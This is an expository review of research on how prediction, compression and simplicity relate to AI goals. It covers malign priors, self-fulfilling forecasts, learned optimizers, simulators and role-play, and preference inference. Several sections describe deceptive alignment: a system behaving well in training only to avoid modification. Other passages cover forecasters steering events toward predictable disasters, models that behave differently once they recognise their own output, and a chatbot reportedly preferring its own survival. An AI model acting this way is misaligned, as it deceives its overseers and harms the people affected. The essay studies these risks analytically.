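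Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved from scepticism to partial agreement. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't take into account that a computer somewhere in the world is doing the predicting, so it gives weight to the possibility that its data comes from inside a star. Agents who care only about influencing decision-makers would ignore such places, which gives their programs an advantage. However, the argument also needs a universe that is simple, develops intelligent life fairly early, has vast computing power and contains beings who care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth adds that the threat fades as data accumulates without interference, and guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the details of Solomonoff induction aren't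 essential, which would mean the problem isn't specific to compression.

Trained networks are very different from the ideal. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights of one network in small steps rather than weighing all possible programs against one another. A trained language model also does far too little computation per token to simulate a universe. This rules out the literal scenario for language models, but not a more modest one in which training finds an efficient procedure that predicts well in pursuit of some other objective.

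### Forecasts that change events

One proposal for safe AI is to build an oracle, a system that makes forecasts but does not autonomously pursue goals (Oesterheld et al., 2023, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*). In October 2019 the researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a forecasting machine whose forecasts influence what people do. LessWrong lists the story under *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, which defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely when someone makes it.

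Suppose again that a system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the published forecast is below 75%, the bank fails with probability 0.5. A forecast of 75% or more starts a run, and the bank fails with probability 0.99. The average code length for the outcome is then as follows.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Average code length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
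| 60% | 50% | 1.03 bits |
| 75% | 99% | 0.43 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

The forecasts of 50% and 99% are both self-fulfilling, since each is correct once the system has published it. A system that selects forecasts for expected accuracy will publish 99%, because its expected loss is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for 50%, and the bank will then almost certainly fail. A forecast of 75% also scores better than 50%, even though it is incorrect.

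Such a system is an agent in the sense used here, and its goal is a short code. A predictor might also publish 99%, but only because it already expected a run.

The preference for 99% also arises when accuracy is measured in units other than bits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers strictly proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts as long as the forecasts don't affect events. All of these rules give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme, so a forecaster that can influence events has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Hudson mentions a worst case in which this incentive threatens human survival, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

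Sometimes no self-fulfilling forecast exists. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Forecasting 90% triggers the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while forecasting 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, so the patient is left with a 90% risk of death. Its expected log loss is about 0.64 bits, compared with 1.49 bits for a forecast just above 70%.

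### Which training rewards influence

Pretraining on a fixed collection of text gives a network no direct reward for influencing the text it predicts. The next token is already fixed when training begins, so the network can shorten the code only by giving that token a higher probability. During training, the network receives the real preceding text rather than its own guesses. If web pages written by one model enter the training data of the next, the first model has affected the data, but the second round of training again treats its text as given. The first model is not rewarded for having made the web more predictable.

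Online training differs because the system keeps learning from events after it has published its forecasts. Suppose developers adjust the bank forecaster after every outcome without accounting for the forecast's effect on that outcome. If it starts at 60%, half the banks fail and its forecast moves towards 50%. If it starts at 80%, nearly all of them fail and its forecast moves towards 99%. It can therefore settle on the destructive forecast, but only because of where it started, since this method never compares the 1 bit at 50% with the 0.08 bits at 99%. A mathematician in Demski's story points out that a learning algorithm may also cycle without settling. An ordinary learner would do this in the intensive care example, with its forecasts moving back and forth across the 70% threshold.

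Some other kinds of online training do make the comparison. If developers run many versions of the forecaster in different towns and keep those with the best records, they will keep the versions that publish 99%. Hudson mentions this kind of selection, known as population-based training, along with economic competition between forecasters. Reinforcement learning has the same effect if the reward is the accuracy score. A trial forecast of 99% helps to cause a run on the bank and so gets a high score, and training then makes that forecast more likely.

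*Predictors as Agents* describes a related setup, in which training minimizes the difference between a system's predictions and its actual future inputs. A powerful enough system would learn that its predictions affect those inputs. To be accurate, it would have to output a prediction that stays true after people see it. As the bank example shows, more than one prediction may meet this condition, and a system that searched for the most accurate one would have a reason to prefer 99%.

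Hudson lists two more routes to the same behaviour, which matter more for language models because they don't require online training. A network might learn to search for the outputs with the best expected score, or it might learn only from historical data and then apply what it learned in a setting where it can influence outcomes. A network that did both would behave like an ordinary predictor on a fixed text and start to steer events once someone acts on its forecasts. How likely this is depends on whether training produces internal search.

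### Learned optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

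Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible network weights. It selects among networks by a criterion called the base objective, which in pretraining is the prediction loss. If training produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a learned optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer). Its learned objective is the criterion by which it selects among its own outputs. Developers choose the base objective but not the learned one, which training affects only through the outputs it leads to.

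Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with evolution, which selects roughly for the spread of genes. It produced humans, who make plans but mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. People who decide not to have children pursue their own objectives at the expense of spreading their genes. Hubinger and colleagues stress that this is an analogy and rest their case on more specific arguments.

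One of these arguments is about variety. Noughts and crosses needs only a few fixed rules, but a system that faces many different situations may do better by working out what to do in each. Let $P$ be the total optimization effort available in training, measured in bits, and $N$ the number of situations that each need a different policy. Installing the ability to do $x$ bits of search at run time uses up $f(x)$ bits of the training effort, and the rest goes into tuning the network for individual situations. Each situation then benefits from

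$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits of optimization. For illustration, let $P$ be 10,000 and let each bit of search cost 100 bits to install. With 10 situations, tuning alone provides 1,000 bits for each, while putting everything into search provides only 100. With 1,000 situations, tuning provides 10 bits for each and search still provides 100. Hubinger and colleagues describe the formula as a toy model that rests on questionable simplifications.

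They also suggest that predicting people may require an internal process resembling human judgment, including motives for preferring one decision to another. A network that can reason about how people plan could reuse the same machinery to make plans. This is the reason that applies most directly to language models, which learn from text written by people. However, a network could still represent many people's plans without adopting any of them.

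It is less clear whether training could find a learned optimizer. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which usually has to improve the score, and half of a search procedure may not improve it. Search is easier to learn for networks that are larger or can store intermediate results. Building a search procedure into the system by hand reduces the need to learn one. Hubinger and colleagues offered theory instead of examples because they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Researchers later looked for them inside trained networks.

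### Search as a form of compression

Another of their reasons is a compression argument. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. In their example, a network has to get through a single long maze. It could store every turn, but a general method for finding paths has a much shorter description. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, although it was trained on only one.

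Suppose the route has 10,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing the turns takes 10,000 bits. A 300-byte path-finding program takes 2,400 bits, plus about 20 bits to specify a destination if the maze has a million squares, so search is a much shorter code. But every other square also takes about 20 bits to specify, so the saving is the same whichever destination the program contains. Compression is therefore a reason to expect search here, but not to expect any particular destination.

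Performance in training rules out most of the goals an agent could have, but it may not rule out all of them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things score equally well there, and they behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

Hubinger and colleagues also use description length to argue about the learned objective. Many more objectives fit the training data than match the base objective everywhere, so they expect some of the mismatched ones will usually be simpler than any exact match. For example, early humans could not observe DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of it to care directly about spreading their genes. An aversion to pain or a desire for food takes far less to specify, because pain and food relate directly to sensory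 input. This is a reason to doubt that the learned objective will match the base objective. It is also a reason to expect simple stand-ins more often than complicated ones, although one that is too crude will score badly in training. The argument doesn't identify which stand-in a network will have.

The result also depends on penalizing length rather than running time. Hubinger and colleagues expect a length penalty to favour learned optimizers and a running-time penalty to discourage them, since stored rules are faster to use than a search. The need for computation therefore weakens this argument much as it weakened Christiano's. But a running-time penalty could make the objectives of any learned optimizers worse, because an agent can pursue a simple stand-in without working out each time how its actions affect the base objective.

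### How the two objectives can differ

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. They describe several ways this could happen, mostly using cleaning robots as examples.

The learned objective might be a proxy, something that correlates with the base objective during training. A robot whose objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible will clean well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. If its objective is instead to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, it will clean well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. In other cases, the learned objective only approximates the base objective because the network can't represent it exactly. A robot can also behave well because of a mistaken belief. If its objective is to minimize the amount of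 stuff in existence, and it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, it will clean until it learns that the dirt still exists.

For a pretrained language model, the base objective is to encode the training text in as few bits as possible. A learned optimizer might search for the most probable continuation, or for whatever text would have the highest measured accuracy, even if that text makes itself accurate by influencing events. These two objectives favor the same predictions on a fixed text but different ones once the model's outputs have consequences, as in the example of the red doors in the two mazes.

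### Deceptive alignment

The most worrying kind of mismatch is deceptive alignment, in which a system has an objective different from the base objective but scores well during training because it expects that training would otherwise change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the base objective is to reach corner A of a grid, while the system's objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible over five runs. Training can modify the system only after each of the first two runs. If the system goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B in the last three.

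Hubinger and colleagues list three requirements. The system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, since otherwise the system has no reason to protect it. The system must also have some understanding of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

Two of these are fairly easy to imagine in a language model, because its training text includes explanations of how developers train language models and when they stop. An objective that extends across updates is more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues think the training setup would most plausibly encourage such an objective if actions in one episode affected later episodes. A network's outputs during pretraining have no such effects, so prediction on a fixed text doesn't reward it for caring about what happens after an update. Such an objective could still arise by accident,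 or during later training on long tasks.

Here too, description length gives only partial guidance about which objective a system will have. A deceptive system might be simpler than one with the base objective built in, because it can store some other objective and work out the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing all of it. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system whose objective is to do whatever the base objective turns out to be can make the same saving without being deceptive. They also note that a deceptive system has to look for opportunities to defect, which is a disadvantage if computing time is limited.

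The code length of the training data cannot reveal a deceptive network either, because a network with the goal of avoiding modification can assign the same probabilities as one that only predicts the next token.

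## 2020 to 2023: language models described as simulators, role-players and predictors

Before 2020, writers on AI risk mostly sorted imagined advanced systems by how people would use them. An agent would pursue a goal in the world, an oracle would answer questions, and a tool would do one kind of job. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, didn't fit this scheme. If a user typed the opening of a speech for or against a new motorway, it would continue arguing for the same side. It was also an unreliable oracle, because it gave whatever answer was likely to come next in the text, which could be a common mistake. The philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

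The 2019 work on learned optimizers was about whether a network might acquire one hidden objective. GPT-3's outputs openly expressed many objectives that contradicted one another.

### Inferring the author of a text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes infer a writer's purpose, which the text itself rarely states. When a model predicts the next word, it may form a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. That representation then affects what the model generates, much as a person's intentions affect what they write.

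Andreas demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. About a third of the articles it then generated were consistent with A and about a third with B, so neither set can be called the beliefs of the network as a whole. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A articles, it generated text like an A author's 89% of the time.

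Real models show traces of this too. Andreas describes a 2017 network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Another experiment used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. With the ordinary prompt, large models gave more wrong answers than small ones. Larger models usually compress text better, and compressing web text well requires giving popular errors a high probability, so a model can become better at compression without becoming more likely to tell the truth.

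Andreas is careful not to overstate this. Even with Professor Smith, 42% of the answers were wrong, and the experiments found only limited aspects of belief and desire.

A small calculation shows how a prompt can change apparent goals. Suppose a model has learned about two authors, Ann and Ben, who are equally common in its training text. When a story reaches a button, Ann writes "press the button" with probability 0.95 and Ben does so with probability 0.05. If nothing indicates who is writing, the model gives those words a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. Now suppose the story contains a phrase that Ann uses nine times as often as Ben. The probability that Ann is the author rises to 0.9, and the model's prediction becomes

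$$0.9\times 0.95 + 0.1\times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

Only the model's evidence about the author has changed, not its weights or any aims it may have. A phrase that favoured Ben nine to one would have lowered the probability to 0.14. Either phrase reduces the average code length for the choice from 1 bit to 0.58 bits, so the saving is the same whichever outcome the phrase favours.

### Simulators and simulacra

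In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published an influential essay on the forum LessWrong that proposed calling language models simulators. To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model supplies the rule for how the text develops, and the essay calls the characters in the text "simulacra". It compares the model to the laws of physics. These laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a failing grade is attributed to the student, not to physics. In the same way, the essay argues, a character's knowledge and goals belong to the character rather than to the model.

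The essay's main claim about goals, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis if agents are predictable. A better predictor doesn't have to portray better agents, because it still has to predict fools, and things that aren't agents, such as the weather. A compression argument can therefore support a claim about how capable the simulated agents could be, but not about which of them will appear or what they will want.

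The essay also rejects the idea that the model is an actor who wants to play its parts well. Such an actor would have reason to steer conversations towards predictable text and to resist being switched off, but pretraining on a fixed text doesn't reward this behaviour. The thesis assumes that training has produced a predictor, so it wouldn't apply to a learned optimizer with some other objective.

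Some critics accepted much of this but disliked the word "simulator". Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, considers a prompt that reads like the start of a news report, in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but it could not have determined which staff member wrote it or when. Its prediction covers many possible authors and dates, whereas the word "simulation" suggests a single imagined world. Defenders replied in the comments that they had always understood the term to cover a distribution.

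*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* gives a different kind of counterexample, in which a model writes reviews of nonexistent films and attributes them to characters known for their honesty. A faithful simulation of an honest character would admit to not knowing the film. The behaviour makes more sense if the model is predicting a document, because a review usually follows a heading that announces one.

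### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the same ideas to chatbots. In the simplest kind, a program places a hidden introduction before the user's first message, describing a helpful assistant and giving some sample dialogue. The base model then continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is usually something such an assistant would say. Later messages can add to the description or override it, so a user can turn the assistant into a different character without meaning to.

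A language model need not settle on a single character, unlike an actor in a scripted play, who knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object can play without choosing one, as long as each answer fits its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the text so far.

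The story about the button shows how one random choice from such a distribution can give a character a lasting disposition, even if the model had no preference beforehand. With no clues about the author, the model is equally likely to write that the character presses the button or leaves it alone. If it happens to write "press the button", those words are evidence about the author, and the probability that it is Ann rises to 0.95. If the story then reaches another button, the model gives pressing it a probability of about 0.91. Had the character left the first button alone, that probability would be about 0.09.

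Shanahan and colleagues use this account to explain some alarming conversations from early 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's if it had to pick one. The training text includes many people who fear death and many stories about machines that turn on humans to protect themselves. A model can produce similar text without wanting to survive. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice of the base model underneath.

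"Role play with large language models" (2023) argues that it is not very reassuring to know that a model is only playing a character. If a character that is trying to survive can send emails or move money, its actions have real effects, and learning that the fraudster was only a role does not help a victim of fraud. For practical purposes, the character's goals matter even if the network has none.

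The account also suggests ways to tell one role from another. When a chatbot is making things up, its answers vary widely each time the user regenerates them. When it plays an honest character who has the facts wrong, the answers stay much the same. A character who is lying may also answer consistently, but will adapt the lie to the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer facing two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer has to deceive them about different things, so an investigator who plays both customers can expose the deception.

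Their paper is mainly about base models. They say it is unclear how well the account survives reinforcement learning, which might break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. The later persona selection model extends the idea of learned characters to post-trained assistants.

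### Conditioning a predictive model

A network's skill at prediction doesn't show what it is doing internally. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things a powerful pretrained model might be: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimizes its own prediction loss, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. They argue that people can't safely use a model for anything if they know only that it was trained to predict, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. They then assume that the model is a predictor and ask how people could use it safely.

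"Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) treats the training data as the output of a camera. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to web pages, and web pages to a training set. A prompt is evidence that the camera has recorded a certain piece of text. The model infers what state of the world probably produced that text and predicts what the camera would record next. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

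On this view, a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, even when it is phrased as a command. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organization, the model wrote that the document contained a full solution. The new label changed the kind of document the model predicted, but it did not necessarily make the model try harder, because the prompt could only specify a document that claims to solve the problem.

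A request for outstanding work might also raise the probability a model assigns to the author being an AI. Suppose a model estimates that advanced AI systems write 1% of research papers, and that such a system is a thousand times as likely as a human team to produce a paper as good as the one in the prompt. Given the prompt, it will assign a probability of about 91% to an AI author. It will then output what it predicts that AI would write, which could include attempts to manipulate the reader. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a potentially fatal problem. Their main remedy is to ask for predictions of humans doing research in a world without advanced AI.

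They endorse the prediction orthogonality thesis, so they expect that prompts can direct a predictor towards very different ends. But they also assume that the model always outputs its best available prediction and never writes something just to make later text easier to predict. Pretraining on a fixed text favours this short-sightedness, but it also trains the network to process early tokens in ways that improve its predictions of later ones. The loss alone doesn't show whether a trained model actually chooses its outputs in this short-sighted way.

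### A number in place of a character

An earlier system used a number to specify how well the predicted agent should do. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on records of games and simulated robots. At each step, a record lists the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. The network learns to predict the action from everything before it. To use the network, someone enters a desired total, such as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program carries out the predicted action, subtracts any reward received from the total and runs the network again to predict the next action.

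In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model on random walks through a small network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step taken before reaching a target. Hardly any of the walks were efficient, but when they asked for the highest total reward that seemed achievable from each point, the model produced the shortest routes. It had learned which moves tend to come before high totals, so it could combine the good parts of many bad walks. On four Atari games, it was competitive with a leading specialised method in three. In the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 against that method's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

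The user can request success or failure from the same weights by changing the total in the prompt, so that number works much like a goal. The network predicts which action usually appears in records with the requested total, rather than selecting actions for their expected effects. When outcomes depend partly on luck, these two methods can give different actions.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates this with a game that offers one safe action and two gambles. In a simplified version, the safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 5 one time in ten and loses 5 otherwise. Every record with a total of 5 contains the gamble, so a network that receives a request for 5 will predict the gamble with certainty, which matches the records perfectly. But acting on that prediction loses 4 on average, while an agent that maximized expected reward would take the safe 1. The network treats a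 lucky result as evidence about the action, just as a language model might treat a brilliant paper as evidence about its author.

The number doesn't always have much influence. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several of these models and consistently found a large gap between the requested total and the total achieved. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing the request made almost no difference. To fix this, the paper adds a penalty during training whenever a higher request leads to an action that scores lower on a separate estimate of future reward. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial number above the highest total theoretically possible, because this tends to produce better play.

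### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a language model's ability to portray so many people doesn't mean that it thinks roughly as they do, or that it can't become more intelligent than the people it learned from. Someone making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" can say anything, but a predictor has to work out what this particular speaker will say. If the predictor gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, the word takes 2.3 bits to encode. A predictor that could only guess among a million equally likely strings would need about 20 bits. To save the difference, the first predictor would have to know a great deal about the speaker's mind.

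Yudkowsky gives several examples of text that is easier to write than to predict. Anyone with the right program can turn a phrase into a hash, a scrambled code that is extremely hard to reverse. If a web page lists the hash before the phrase, a predictor would have to reverse the hash to get the phrase right. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists may not have been able to predict. A model also has to predict people's mistakes. An actress who can predict your exact mistakes and reproduce them on stage is less error-prone than you are.

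Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPT models came to think as humans do to solve it. This weakens one reason for expecting language models to contain learned optimizers, namely that predicting people may require an internal process resembling human judgment. It also means that a model can write convincingly about wanting something without having anything that resembles a human desire. The model could still be harmful, however, because an unfamiliar kind of mind could have goals too.

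Commenters objected that the essay's title is about what GPT models are, whereas its argument is about the task that developers train them on. A fact about the task doesn't settle what the trained network is. The network might solve much of the task by imitation, do badly at the parts that imitation can't handle, and still have a low average loss. Commenters also disputed the claim that the task is "harder". A task's difficulty depends on how well it has to be done, and predicting text moderately well may be easier than getting through an ordinary human day. Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower claim that a model can still improve at the task after it reaches human ability. That seems right, and it supports the compression argument about capability, but it doesn't show how the network works inside or what goals, if any, it has.

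Greenblatt shows how weakly the loss can constrain what a model does when it generates text. Suppose we alter a good language model so that it always gives a 1% probability to a token that never appears in the training data. The other probabilities shrink slightly, which raises the loss on real text by only about 0.0145 bits per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the added token will appear with probability 0.99996. We can then give the model any behaviour we like after that point without changing its loss on real text any further, since real text never contains the token.

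In some cases even this small increase in loss disappears. Suppose every document began with a hash followed by the phrase it was computed from. A model could easily check whether the two match, but might be unable to produce a matching pair. It could then recognize its own output by the mismatch, and do anything from that point on without affecting its loss. A perfect predictor could not behave this way, because its outputs would have the same distribution as the training data. But every real model is imperfect, so a low code length doesn't rule out unusual goals that show up only in generation. Greenblatt constructed these examples deliberately, and they don't suggest that ordinary training would produce such a model.

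Scott Alexander (2026) also distinguishes a training task from its product in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a reply to people who dismiss AI systems as "just" next-token predictors. Like the 2019 work on learned optimizers, the essay compares training with evolution. Someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about survival or reproduction. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, a theory called predictive coding, yet people doing arithmetic don't feel that they are predicting anything.

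As an example from inside a language model, Alexander cites a study of how Anthropic's Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curve to compare this count with the line's length. Prediction training produced this mechanism, but nobody could have deduced it from the training objective.

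The essay is about thought, but its reasoning also applies to goals. Training a network to predict doesn't imply that it wants to predict, or that it wants nothing. Alexander compares the company that designs an AI system to evolution, so the system's motives could depend on what its developers select for as well as on the text it learned to predict.

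## 2017 to 2024: whether simplicity picks out a goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that the shortest explanations of a system's behaviour include some with opposite goals and some with no goal at all. They concluded that Occam's razor, though it works well for predicting a sequence of numbers, can't be used to find out what a system wants. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers asked instead whether simplicity makes some goals more likely to arise in advanced AI systems.

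### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann studied how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. Many methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. But real mistakes follow patterns, so the machine has to work out both what a person wants and how that person tends to go wrong.

The paper treats these as two separate objects, a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. If the person's policy is $\pi$, a pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the behaviour when $p(R)=\pi$.

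Suppose someone always turns left at a fork in the road. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Explanation | Planner | Score for left | Score for right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent seeker of what lies left | Take the road with the higher score | +1 | −1 |
| Incompetent seeker of what lies right | Take the road with the lower score | −1 | +1 |
| Habit with no goal | Go left whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 |

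Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. This matters for a machine that is supposed to help, because whatever it does, it falls short of the best result under some possible reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

More observation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bakery moves from the left-hand road to the right-hand road, and the person starts turning right. That rules out a habit of turning left, but the person could still have a habit of walking to the bakery, or could want to avoid it and always pick the wrong road. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. In the earlier example of an agent trained among red doors, we could use a maze with blue doors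 to tell whether it was looking for doors or red things, but only if we assumed that it was good at getting what it wanted.

### Why the shortest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann add a preference for short descriptions because it often makes this kind of inference possible. They measure each planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity and consider three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can construct from the policy $\pi$ alone. The first combines a planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whatever action scores highest at that moment, with a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for all others. The third reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward.

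Applied to a whole life, the greedy pair implies that people want everything they do, including losing their keys, even though it looks like common sense when applied to a single choice.

These degenerate pairs are almost as short as any compatible pair can be. A short program can recover $\pi$ from any compatible pair by applying $p$ to $R$, and another short program can turn $\pi$ into a degenerate pair. Suppose the shortest description of someone's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these programs takes 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and a degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100.

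Reversing a goal is just as cheap. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so if a pair explains the behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed explains it too, at the cost of two minus signs. In the programming language Python, the first two explanations of the left turn can have exactly the same length. One uses `max` where the other uses `min`, and a minus sign moves from one score to the other.

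The paper also argues that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, since formally defining "reasonable" would nearly solve the whole problem. A reasonable explanation has to specify how biased a person is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. A reasonable explanation therefore seems to need information that isn't in the policy.

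This evidence is at most suggestive, but the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest, a pair with the opposite goal would be about as short. The proofs assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly, because a language could be designed to give any chosen pair the shortest code. Penalizing running time as well as length doesn't help, since a habit takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

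The result is about an observer choosing among explanations, so it doesn't depend on how training picks a network. But it limits what we could conclude if training always found the shortest program for some behaviour. In the earlier maze example, that program contained a path-finding method and a destination. We could describe the destination as the program's goal, or use only a few more bits to describe the whole program as a planner that ignores its reward.

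### What could break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. At the fork, the assumption that adults rarely fail at choices this easy would rule out the incompetent seeker but not the habit.

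Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact negatives of each other.

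Suppose we can read Alice's decision procedure. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she appears to want money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she appears to want Bob to win. This inference works only if variables with names such as "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest. The quantities inside a human brain or a trained neural network have no labels, so researchers have to establish what they represent before using them as evidence about goals.

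### Whether capable minds drift towards simple goals

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that simplicity might change a mind's goals from the inside. He was restating some of Yudkowsky's ideas and called the argument speculative.

Ngo starts from the compression view of intelligence, crediting Hutter, and infers that more intelligent minds should have more compressed representations, whatever training or reasoning produces them. A mind also has to represent its goals, so those should become simpler too.

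Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are ones that a mind can score by adding up many small parts that don't interact, and that they would apply almost everywhere. A goal about the contents of one room needs a definition of "room" that covers odd cases, whereas a goal about everything that light from here could ever reach has a cleaner boundary. A system with such a goal might try to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to people. Ngo calls these patterns "squiggles", a term from Yudkowsky.

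Training should work against this, since a system that makes squiggles will do badly at its assigned tasks. Ngo's answer relies on deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only to protect its long-term goal. Such a system's behaviour hardly depends on what the goal is, so regularization, the part of training that favours simpler networks, could keep simplifying the goal without changing the behaviour. The argument therefore assumes that training favours simple representations of goals as well as of facts, and that the training score no longer constrains the goal.

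Ngo compares this with utilitarian philosophers, some of whom reduce honesty, dignity and kindness to a single quantity such as pleasure. Taken to an extreme, this would mean filling the universe with matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One commenter doubted that these philosophers' stated theories match what they care about, since they may still raise families and listen to complex music. Ngo agreed that most aren't fully committed to the theory, but found it striking that they care about such an outcome at all.

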